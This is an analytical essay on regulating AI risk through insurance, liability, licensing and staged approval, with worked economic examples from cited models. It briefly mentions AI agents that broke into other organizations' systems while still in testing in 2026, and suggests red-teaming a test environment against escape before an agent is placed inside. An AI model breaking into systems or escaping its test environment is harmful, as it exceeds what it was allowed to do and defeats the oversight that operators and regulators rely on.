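Insurers normally set prices from past claims. This works for AI systems that have been in use for some time, as long as the systems and their uses don't change much. For a new kind of risk, insurers often sell small policies with many exclusions and wait for claims to come in. They can also model the causes of losses, as they do for hurricanes, or refuse to insure anyone who doesn't take certain precautions. Insurers that cover hacking, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in.

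Insurers can't safely wait for claims if the first one could bankrupt them, so they tend to leave the market or charge a great deal. Trout expects them to charge more than 10% of the policy limit to cover AI catastrophes, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical policies against hacking. At 10% a year, an insurer with no other costs would break even by paying out the full limit once every ten years. Few people think AI catastrophes will be that common, so much of the price would be for uncertainty.

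Insurers have priced rare disasters better when they had thought of them beforehand. Life insurers had models of pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered business interruptions hadn't expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

The best evidence that insurers can estimate risk well comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers usually charge more when they are unsure, so their figure may reflect caution as much as knowledge.

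AI also threatens the basic method of insurance, which is to pool many risks that are unlikely to go wrong together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the businesses all rely on the same AI model and a single flaw would affect them all, there will usually be no claims, but in 1% of years there will be 1,000. The average annual cost is $10 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $1 billion available.

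### AI exclusions in 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Until recently, a business's general liability policy usually covered harm from AI because nothing in it said otherwise, an arrangement known as "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. ISO drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for these policies. One of the exclusions removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include most chatbots and coding agents.

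In August, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and found no replacement from state-licensed (*admitted*) insurers. A month later, the exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, had described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. By November, the exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers that most of their clients hadn't checked.

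Victims can still sue a business that has lost its coverage, but they may collect less. Lyons attributes the exclusions partly to the lack of past claims and partly to the risk of many identical losses, such as when a badly adjusted AI inspection system lets a factory ship thousands of defective products. So insurers are responding to unpredictability by leaving businesses and their victims to bear at least some of the losses.

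These exclusions may not last. Twenty years ago, insurers similarly excluded hacking from ordinary policies, then built a large market in separate policies for it. Some companies already sell AI coverage, including the reinsurer Munich Re and the startups Armilla and Testudo. Some British insurers are writing AI coverage explicitly into their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

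The exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI. Trout says existing policies provide far too little coverage for the catastrophes a leading developer might cause, and estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. That would pay for the $10 billion accident in the worked example, but not for the $10 trillion disaster Weil imagines.

### When insurers can act as regulators

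Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. The company didn't fund the article, but it could benefit from laws that require AI insurance. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm if their efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. They can do this only if there is a problem to correct, such as developers that can't pay for the harm they cause, race to release products or underestimate the danger. Trout thinks all of this is true of the leading AI developers, because the company that moves fastest is probably among those that most underestimate the risk.

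Insurers also need good reasons to make the effort. Trout finds that this is more likely under four conditions:

- **A few large customers.** Inspecting one company with a $500 million policy is cheaper than inspecting 5,000 companies with $100,000 policies.
- **A specialized insurer.** The best results have mostly come from *mutuals*, insurers that belong to their policyholders, who have a direct interest in fewer accidents.
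- **Little competition between insurers.** If an insurer pays for safety research, its rivals can use the results without sharing the cost.
- **Clear and strict liability.** An insurer can save money either by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid paying for them. Some insurers against hacking have hired lawyers who bury damaging information. Strict liability leaves lawyers less to argue about.

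Negligence can work better than strict liability when developers can't pay, but this reverses if they have enough insurance and the insurer can observe their care. Strict liability then leads to the right amount of care without a court having to decide what that amount is.

Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement that many AI companies carry, say, $100 million of coverage for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and the largest developers would use a *captive*, an insurance company they own. A captive brings in no outside money and is unlikely to challenge its owner.

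The alternative is to require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance against specific catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more, and to bar them from using captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Insurers told Trout that coverage of a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects that nobody would sell coverage above $500 million. Governments would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or threaten to make insurers cover the risk together.

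Shavell's analysis implies that the ban on captives could make rich developers less careful. Suppose a developer with $10 billion could cause a $2 billion accident, with the same chance of an accident for each level of care as before. It can pay in full, so without insurance it spends $5.30 million on care, and the chance of an accident is 1 in 2,000. If it has to buy $2 billion of coverage and the insurer can't observe its care, it has no financial reason to be careful. A deductible that left it to pay the first $500 million would raise its spending to $3.91 million. Requiring rich developers to buy insurance is therefore a good idea only if the insurer can judge AI safety well.

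Trout admits that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI company from an unsafe one, but argues that even a crude premium, based on how many people use a system and for what, makes it more expensive to release dangerous systems widely. Trout is right, but such a premium doesn't reward a developer for making a particular system safer.

### The nuclear precedent

When the US government first opened nuclear power to private companies, most electricity companies refused to build plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability, required them to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above the private coverage. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, because none wanted to take the risk alone.

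The system now has two layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put that limit at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion, which makes $15.5 billion with the private insurance. A possible 5% surcharge would bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that.

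Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning only the developer would owe damages, so several companies wouldn't all need insurance for the same accident. Because insurers won't sell unlimited coverage, liability would be capped, though well above what the developer could pay by itself. The government would cover losses that insurers can't. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

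Nuclear insurers behave somewhat like regulators. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and charges higher premiums for plants that do badly. The industry's mutual insurer covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to police itself. The institute once got two senior executives of a power company fired by passing its warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

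But plant owners already had insurance in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. They set up the institute and the mutual only afterward, once they had seen that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They had been obliged to share the cost of each other's accidents since 1975, but that hadn't been enough to prompt them, perhaps because they would pay only after an accident.

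American nuclear plants have always needed a government license, and Trout calls the regulator's power to revoke licenses an important check when pressure from the industry fails. Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for adding insurance to licensing, not for replacing licensing with insurance. It can't show how safe the plants would have been with insurance alone.

Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI models. A plant's design changes little over decades, and engineers understand how it can fail. An AI developer may release several models in a year, and each may have abilities that even its testers did not expect.

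### A fund for victims

Liability insurance pays only if somebody is liable, so it doesn't help a victim who loses in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes paying such victims from a guarantee fund, like the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies would have to contribute in advance. Victims could apply to the fund instead of suing, and would give up the right to sue if they accepted its offer.

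Insurance is an attractive way to compensate people for unpredictable harm, and it could be cheaper than going to court. Shavell cites an estimate that American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with lawyers and others taking the rest.

A fund makes companies more careful only if riskier companies pay more. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to a fund that pays out $100 million a year. One of them causes $20 million of the harm and could halve it by spending $5 million on safety. The fund would save $10 million, but the developer's own contribution would fall by only $1 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. If its contribution matched the harm it was likely to cause, it would save the full $10 million.

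Erdélyi and Erdélyi strongly favor contributions based on risk for this reason, though they admit these are complicated to work out. Michigan's fund for fuel tanks shows what can happen without them. But a fund that charges by risk has to estimate how dangerous each AI system is, including the risk of the unforeseeable harms the fund exists to cover. For harms nobody has thought of, it may only be able to raise a company's contributions after the first victims apply.

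They also thought in 2020 that an AI crisis large enough to empty such a fund was a "highly remote possibility", but many researchers would now disagree. After a $10 billion accident, a fund with $1 billion could cover no more of the damage than a developer with $1 billion could.

### Who makes the prediction

A developer that must have insurance before it operates needs an insurer's permission, much as a drug company needs a regulator's. Compulsory insurance is therefore a rule set in advance. It relies on the insurer to estimate, before anyone gets hurt, how likely an accident is. If AI were too unpredictable for any rule set in advance to work, compulsory insurance wouldn't work either.

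Insurers have some advantages over regulators in predicting the risk. They lose money if they underestimate it. They can also raise a premium when they are unsure and lower it as they learn more, while a licensing authority often has to say yes or no. But an insurer cares about the claims it will have to pay, which may be much smaller than the harm if victims can't prove what caused their injuries.

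The government would still have to make some predictions itself, because it would have to choose which developers need insurance, for which disasters and for how much. If no insurer would sell the coverage, the government would also have to decide whether to let the requirement act as a ban, force insurers to sell, or cover the risk with public money. If it chose public money, it would need to estimate the risk before it could charge developers a sensible price.

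The amount of coverage matters most for the worst disasters, because a policy limit caps the insurer's losses just as limited assets cap a developer's. An insurer with a $2 billion limit has good reason to make accidents less likely, but no financial reason to pay for a precaution that would only reduce the damage from a disaster from $200 billion to $2 billion.

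## Licensing and approval that learn from testing and use

Unlike an insurer, a licensing authority doesn't have to price the risk in advance. It can require a company to provide evidence that a product is safe before releasing it, limit the first release to a few people, and withdraw permission if something goes wrong.

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI, recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration used this requirement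 to refuse approval for thalidomide, before anyone had found that it caused birth defects.

Kelsey could withhold approval without predicting the birth defects, because the company had to show that its drug was safe and she wasn't satisfied that it had. An authority can treat an AI system the same way, even if nobody can predict what the system will do. But the authority still has to decide what evidence to demand, which takes some idea of what might go wrong. That was easy in 1937, since anyone could have thought to test whether a medicine was poisonous.

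### How much a test is worth

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 million of harm and otherwise yields $100 million of benefits. A test costs $5 million, catches 80% of harmful systems and never flags a safe one. A regulator has three options, with these values to society in millions of dollars:

- **Release the system at once:** 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10
- **Ban it:** 0
- **Test it, and release it if it passes:** 0.9 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 5 = 65

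The 0.02 is the chance that the system is harmful and the test misses it. Without the test, the regulator should ban the system, even though it is probably safe. The test lets society keep all the benefits of safe systems and avoid most of the harm.

The regulator doesn't need to know the 10% chance of harm accurately. If the chance of harm is p, immediate release is worth 100 − 1,100p and testing first is worth 95 − 300p. Testing first is the best option whenever p is between about 0.6% and 32%. Two experts could disagree about the chance of harm by a factor of 50 and still agree that the developer should run the test. They would need a rough idea of how bad the harm could be and how good the test is, but this takes much less knowledge than predicting the system's behavior.

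If there is no rule, and the developer keeps the benefits but is strictly liable for the harm, it can't pay more in damages than it owns.

| Developer's assets ($ million) | Expected gain if it releases at once | Expected gain if it tests first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 81 |
| 50 | 85 | 84 |

The test has an 8% chance of catching a harmful system, so it saves the developer 8% of its assets on average. That is more than the test's $5 million price only if the developer has more than $62.5 million. The developer with $50 million saves $1 million by skipping the test, although testing is worth $75 million more to society than immediate release. A rule requiring the test would work for both developers.

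### An approval scheme for frontier AI

*Certified Safe* describes in detail how an agency could approve the most capable AI models. It adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft:

1. While planning a model, the developer reports how much computation it will use for training. Only models that need more than 10^26 operations have to go through the rest of the process. No model had passed that level in 2024. The agency could also include a smaller model if its design was unusual.
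2. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, the data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of its data centers. It also predicts how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
3. During training, the developer tests the model at those points. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later predictions, and the agency can demand stronger safeguards or pause the training.
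4. Meanwhile, the agency lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
5. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the agency approves it and sets conditions for its use.
6. After release, the developer has to maintain the required safety and security measures, and the agency can order a recall.

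The scheme uses developers' predictions but can work even when they are wrong. The board could stop training if a model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further. A bad prediction is also evidence that the developer doesn't understand its model well. Developers have a reason to predict carefully, because they would pay for unnecessary safeguards if they guessed too high and risk a pause if they guessed too low.

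Writing the list of requirements is harder. It should be complete enough that a model meeting every item is safe to release, and each item should be testable by experiment. Aircraft regulators, who have decades of experience to draw on, have such lists. One rule requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers while creating an illusion of safety. It suggests that early requirements might rely more on general principles.

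Neither an agency nor a developer who fears lawsuits can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Both have to discover such dangers through use, which is safer if only a few people use the system at first.

### A trial before full release

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) studied trials of this kind in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an AI system may harm people who don't use it, and nobody knows by how much. A developer can release the system to everyone at once, or give it to a small group first and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The developer also chooses how novel to make the system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects are more uncertain.

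One study found that approval alone isn't enough. Even if an agency makes the right decision about every finished system, developers will build systems that are too novel, because other people bear most of the harm. Full liability solves this problem if developers can pay. If the damages they owe can't exceed their revenue, they take too many risks before a trial, like any other judgment-proof company.

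After the trial, however, liability works despite the limit on damages, because in this version the trial reveals exactly how harmful the system is. If the damages would use up all the revenue, the developer gains nothing by selling the system and withdraws it. Otherwise, the developer pays the damages in full and makes the right choice. The limit affects the developer's decision only while the risk is unknown.

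In 2023 they therefore favored requiring a trial and holding developers liable afterward. This combination is the best policy whenever a trial is worthwhile, but it wastes time on systems that are almost certainly safe. Rebelo told Kellogg Insight, in *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), that testing everything would be like repeating a clinical trial "because you changed the color of an aspirin pill". A regulator could exempt systems that differ little from existing ones.

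By May 2026 they had reached a different conclusion. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) kept the title *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* but recommended a two-stage approval process, without liability. They had changed the model in three ways:

- The developer has already designed the system, so it no longer chooses how novel to make it.
- Developers are more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic each one is.
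- A trial needs a reasonable number of users, may reveal nothing, and leaves some uncertainty even when it succeeds.

Liability fails because the developers are optimistic. A developer who thinks harm is almost impossible expects to pay almost nothing. In the earlier example, the developer with $200 million would skip the test if it believed the chance of harm was 1%, because the test would then save it only $1.6 million on average. Even under full liability, an extremely optimistic developer would skip the test, however rich it was. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance and adjust it for each developer's optimism, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

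The two-stage policy avoids this problem. Let u be the benefit of the system to one user, N the number of people in the country, and h the harm each user is expected to cause each of those people. (This leaves out harm to the users themselves and to the developer.) If u is at least Nh, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it allows only a trial. It then repeats the comparison using what the trial revealed, and either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will want to release the system at least as widely as the regulator allows.

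The best number of people in the trial is

κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number that guarantees useful information. Λ is the value of that information divided by the expected net cost of letting one more person take part. The chance of learning something from a trial with μ users is (μ/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose N is 1 million, κ is 10,000, α is ½ and Λ is 0.01. The trial should then have 2,500 users, with a 50% chance of success. If each user were twice as costly, it should have only 625, with a 25% chance. Greater danger can therefore justify a smaller trial, even though a smaller trial is less informative.

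Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group before any wider release. No regulator had to order this. In the paper's model, developers also run trials voluntarily when they think the risk to themselves is high enough, but they do so less often than would be best for society.

A trial is a good response when neither the regulator nor the developer knows how a system will behave, because it produces information that both lacked. With trials, a regulator can find out which systems are dangerous, whereas the regulator in Shavell's model had to act without knowing.

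Still, the result depends partly on the assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by society's beliefs and assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society. If the regulator shared society's beliefs and those beliefs were too pessimistic, the same policy would hold back good systems. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risk. The 2026 version also doesn't refute the 2023 one, in which approval alone failed because developers chose systems that were too novel. The 2026 model leaves out that choice, which real developers do make, so there may still be a good reason to add liability to approval.

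This reasoning also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. Suppose that in the earlier example the regulator follows the laboratory test with a trial release to 5% of users. If the system is harmful, it does $50 million of harm instead of $1,000 million, and the regulator withdraws it. If delaying full release costs $5 million in benefits, the whole process is worth $79 million, compared with $65 million without the trial. But if a single user can cause the full $1,000 million of harm, the trial only adds a delay, and the value falls to $60 million. Trials therefore protect well against an agent that sometimes deletes files, but much less against a model that could teach one malicious person to make a biological weapon.

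### When to approve and when to withdraw

Evidence usually arrives gradually, so a regulator also has to decide how much is enough. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator whose confidence in a product rises and falls as evidence comes in. The best policy has three thresholds. For instance, the regulator might approve a product once it is 90% sure that the product is good, reject it if its confidence falls below 20%, and withdraw an approved product if its confidence falls below 50%.

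With these thresholds, a product at 70% can stay on the market if the regulator has already approved it, but a new product at 70% needs more tests. The treatment differs because the regulator can learn more about a new product without exposing the public to it. Once a product is approved, people are getting its benefits, and their use supplies further evidence without extra tests.

Without regulation or liability, the company in this model releases its product immediately and never withdraws it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Strict liability can correct this completely if only the company benefits from a good product. If other people benefit too, full liability makes the company give up too easily, because it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. The company is more willing to keep testing if it is instead ordered to withdraw bad products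 but pays no damages.

The best mix of policies depends on how much other people benefit:

- **If they benefit little,** the regulator should use the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal, and the company should also face some liability. Otherwise it will keep paying for tests of a poor product in the hope of a lucky result.
- **If they benefit a great deal,** there should be no liability, and the regulator should be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. Otherwise the company will do too little testing and abandon products that might have helped many people.

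Henry and colleagues use this to explain why governments treat drugs and aircraft differently. New drugs take an average of twelve years to go from the first laboratory tests to approval, and they say drug companies rarely face liability. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified only 394 days after its first flight, but aircraft makers face serious liability for crashes. In their view, drugs bring larger benefits than aircraft to people other than the manufacturer.

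By this reasoning, AI that speeds up medical research should face less liability than AI that mostly enriches its developer. But the model assumes the company can pay whatever the court charges, and its main version also assumes that bad news accumulates gradually. Henry and colleagues consider sudden accidents separately. In that case, liability doesn't make the company withdraw the product after an accident, because the harm is already done, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

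### Harm that is costly to undo

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, ask when a regulator should let an activity begin if it can stop the activity later at a cost. They conclude that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if the expected effect is bad and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

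Suppose an AI system will do either $100 million of good a year or $140 million of harm, with equal probability. On average it does $20 million of harm a year. After the first year everyone will know which kind it is, and it would then run for two more years. If the regulator withdraws a harmful system at a cost of k million dollars, the expected value of allowing it is

−20 + ½ × 200 − ½k = 80 − ½k

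The regulator should therefore allow it if withdrawal would cost less than $160 million.

If the system is more unpredictable, and does either $200 million of good or $240 million of harm a year, the average is still $20 million of harm. But the good outcome is now worth $400 million over the last two years, and the regulator can still avoid the bad one in those years, so the limit on the cost of withdrawal rises to $360 million. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that, in general, more uncertainty with the same average makes it more attractive to allow the activity and learn from it.

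This model is probably the best theoretical support for governments waiting to see what AI does when they can't predict it. But it doesn't support replacing approval with liability. The model doesn't include liability, and waiting is worthwhile in it because a regulator can end the activity at a low enough cost.

Whether an AI system can be withdrawn depends greatly on how the developer releases it. A company can switch off a model that people use through its servers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model published for anyone to download. Kellogg Insight points out that even if OpenAI wanted to withdraw ChatGPT, the underlying method is already part of many other applications. If release is completely irreversible, the two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues becomes a single decision, which the regulator makes with whatever it knows at the time.

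Companies can also make withdrawal harder on purpose. When the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it wrongly thought that matching their user accounts would be too difficult. Facebook later began to integrate the services, which would make a breakup harder. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals and banks to depend on a system before the regulator has finished studying it. The regulator could respond by requiring customers to keep a working alternative during the trial.

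The threat of withdrawal can also discourage a company from starting a good project, if the company would lose too much when the regulator ended it. The regulator could offer compensation or promise not to reconsider, but promising not to reconsider would be reckless for a system that might turn out to be dangerous. The threat can improve a company's behavior, too. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited message forwarding, which spread misinformation on WhatsApp, partly to please policymakers.

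### What approval can get wrong

Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate. Approval makes the developer produce the evidence, but officials still have to judge it. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer might falsify its results, or get one model approved and release another.

*Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, assumes that regulators can't investigate a product until it is on the market. The paper finds that if regulators then make the best decisions about fines and bans, companies have no reason to investigate harm themselves. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products with unknown effects, so evidence of harm would only lead to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products with unknown effects, but charges so much for known harm that the company earns nothing either way. One remedy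 is to let regulators ban products without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small. Pre-approval has a similar effect, because a developer who doesn't investigate can't sell anything.

Approval also takes time. If waiting for the test reduced the benefits in the worked example by a tenth, testing first would be worth $56 million instead of $65 million. The delay would have to reduce the benefits by about 72% before a ban did as well. A twelve-year process like the one for drugs would easily reduce them that much, since developers replace AI models so quickly. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by having the agency and the developer prepare the release requirements during the months of training.

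Regulators will reject some good systems. If the test wrongly flagged half of all safe systems, testing first would be worth only $20 million. Officials may well be too cautious, because the public notices when they approve a bad product but rarely notices when they reject a good one. Figueroa and colleagues add that many agencies have a duty to protect consumers and so give little weight to companies' profits. They cite the American ban on cyclamate, a sweetener for which other countries found limited evidence of harm. But they also cite the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precaution that prevented severe harm.

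Large companies may gain influence over the agency, and the cost of approval may keep small ones out. The economic models of approval described here all assume a regulator who wants what is best for society, except the one by Figueroa and colleagues, whose regulator favors consumers, so none of them shows how well approval would work if the industry controlled the agency. Aviation gives some reason to worry, since a 2015 government audit cited by Henry and colleagues found that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. *Certified Safe* would have developers help write the requirements for their own models, which could give them similar influence. Juries are harder to influence this way, which is a good reason to keep liability as well.

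A misleading test can be worse than no test. If the test in the worked example caught only 10% of harmful systems, because it didn't represent real use, testing first would be worth −$5 million. A regulator that still believed the test caught 80% would approve systems it should have banned. Testing beats a ban if the test catches more than 15% of harmful systems, so the test doesn't have to be very good, but the regulator has to know roughly how good it is. Real users put the system in situations that the testers didn't think of, so following even the bad test with a trial among 5% of users would raise the value to about $75 million, provided that harm grows with the number of users.

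### Harm before release

Approval at the time of public release comes too late to prevent some harm. The AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 were still in testing, so an agency that only approved products for sale would have had no control over them.

*Certified Safe* would require permission before training begins, with safety and security measures already in place, partly because someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer released it. It also treats use by the developer's own employees as deployment that needs approval, and warns that companies might do this secretly. It does suggest that a government might start by requiring approval only before a model goes on the market and add approval before training later, but the incidents of 2026 are a strong reason not to wait.

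They also mean that a test can cause harm, on top of what it costs to run. If the test in the worked example had a 2% chance of causing $1,000 million of harm, testing first would be worth $45 million instead of $65 million. That is still much better than immediate release or a ban, but a regulator that orders dangerous tests should also set rules for running them. For example, it could require security experts to try to break out of a test environment before the developer puts an agent inside, which wouldn't require anyone to predict what the agent would do if it escaped.

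## Regimes that combine approval with liability

Towns often decide in advance where a cement plant can stand, and if its dust still reaches the hospital next door, the hospital can sue. Companies that produce toxic waste have to follow rules on disposing of it, and they also have to pay if it leaks. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gave examples like these because economists could hardly explain why rules and liability were used together. Most treated the two as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. Shavell was an exception, because he had shown that using both often works best when some injurers can't pay or are never sued.

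Economists have since found other reasons for using both, though each depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

### When nobody knows how much care a court will demand

Under a negligence rule, a company has to guess how careful a court will later say it should have been. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) show that this uncertainty distorts how much care companies take, even if victims always sue and companies can always pay.

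Take the AI system that could cause a $10 billion accident, and give its developer enough money to pay for one. The right amount of care is $6.91 million. Suppose the developer thinks a court might demand anything from $3.91 million to $9.91 million, with every amount equally likely. The average is exactly right. The developer minimizes

x + A(x)R(x)

where x is its spending on care, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that the court demands more than x.

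When the developer spends $6.91 million on care, one more dollar prevents a dollar of expected harm. But the developer has only a 50% chance of having to pay for that harm, so the extra dollar saves it 50 cents on average. The extra dollar also makes a court slightly more likely to find the developer careful, which is worth another 17 cents. Because the developer gets back only 67 cents of that dollar, it cuts its spending to $6.58 million.

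If the developer is only slightly unsure, a little more care makes it far more likely to escape liability. The second effect is then much larger, and the developer spends too much on care.

| What a court might demand ($ million) | What an extra dollar of care saves at 6.91 | What the developer spends ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.41 to 7.41 | $1.50 | 7.14 |
| 3.91 to 9.91 | $0.67 | 6.58 |
| 5.91 to 9.91, with a minimum standard of 5.91 | $1.00 | 6.91 |
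| 6.91 to 9.91, with a minimum standard of 6.91 | $1.33 | 7.14 |

The last two rows add a regulator that sets a minimum standard. Courts then never demand less than the minimum, so a developer that spends $6.91 million is more likely to lose in court and has more to gain from extra care. A minimum of $5.91 million corrects the distortion completely. A regulator acting alone would require $6.91 million, but combining that minimum with negligence makes the developer spend too much.

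A minimum standard helps only if companies would otherwise take too little care. This can happen because uncertainty is great, because companies expect courts to be lenient, or because extra care is very expensive. If companies already take too much care, the standard makes things worse.

Kolstad and colleagues give two examples of how uncertainty about what courts will demand can vary. It is low for car accidents and high for genetic engineering, which was new at the time. AI is more like genetic engineering. In their model, a technology's unpredictability is therefore a reason to add a rule set in advance to negligence liability, the opposite of the four-step argument's conclusion.

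The proof needed a repair because, as Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) point out in a comment with the same title, a court may demand more care because the accident turned out to be a bad one. Suppose an accident is equally likely to do $5 billion or $15 billion of harm, and the court finds the developer careless only in the second case. The developer pays $15 billion when it loses, but the original equation uses the average of $10 billion. The equation is correct if courts award the average harm and the chance of an accident doesn't depend on what the court later decides. Ewerhart and Schmitz call these added assumptions mild, but courts normally award the actual harm, and with AI the size of the harm is one of the main unknowns.

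A more serious objection is that the regulator in this model knows the right amount of care and can enforce it perfectly. The regulator could therefore require $6.91 million of care and abolish liability. Schmitz (2000) concludes in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that the model can't explain why anyone should use liability at all. The model does give a good reason to add a standard where liability already exists, as it does for AI.

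### Rich and poor developers

Schmitz also criticizes Shavell's model, in which liability deters too little partly because some victims never sue. If only a quarter of victims sue, courts could set damages at four times the harm. Schmitz proves that if courts do so and all injurers are equally rich, using both regulation and liability is never better than using the better one alone.

But injurers are not equally rich, and Schmitz shows that this alone can justify using both. In the earlier example, half of all AI systems could do $100 million of harm and half could do $10 billion, and only the developers know which is which. Victims always sue. Suppose that half of the developers of each kind of system have $10 billion and the other half have $1 billion.

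| Policy | Average social cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | 7.28 |
| Regulation alone, with a standard of 6.22 | 7.22 |
| Both, with a standard of 5.83 | 7.10 |
| Liability for rich developers, a standard of 6.22 for poor ones | 6.41 |

Under liability alone, poorer developers spend $4.61 million on their dangerous systems. Adding a standard of $5.83 million makes them spend more. The threat of damages leads richer developers to spend $6.91 million on their dangerous systems without the standard, so it can be lower than under regulation alone.

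The last row does much better because it doesn't make rich developers overspend on their less dangerous systems. Schmitz notes that holding poor people to a stricter standard than rich ones might violate their right to equal treatment. American AI bills tend to hold richer developers to the stricter standard. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version of the FRONTIER Act concentrated its requirements on the largest developers. That makes sense if the largest developers build the most dangerous systems, but Schmitz's model leaves out this possibility by assuming that wealth is unrelated to harm.

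### When courts and regulators make mistakes

Both models justify adding a rule to liability. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) ask when approval should also reduce liability. Lawyers call this reduction a *safe harbor* if a company earns it by meeting a stated standard.

Suppose a medical AI system is worth $100 million to society but earns its developer only $500,000. The system is safe, but it will occasionally be involved in an injury, and a court may wrongly decide that it needed another safeguard. If the developer expects such mistakes to cost it $1 million, it won't release the system, and patients lose the benefit. A regulator could prevent this by examining the system before release and promising the developer protection from liability if the system looks safe.

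The regulator will sometimes certify a dangerous system by mistake, and its developer will then have no reason to add the missing safeguard. Whether the protection should be complete depends on how much harm such a system can be expected to do:

- If it would do $50 million of harm, society still gains from its release, and certified developers should owe nothing.
- If it would do $500 million of harm, certified developers should owe reduced damages. These should be low enough for developers of safe systems to stay in business but high enough to keep some dangerous systems off the market.

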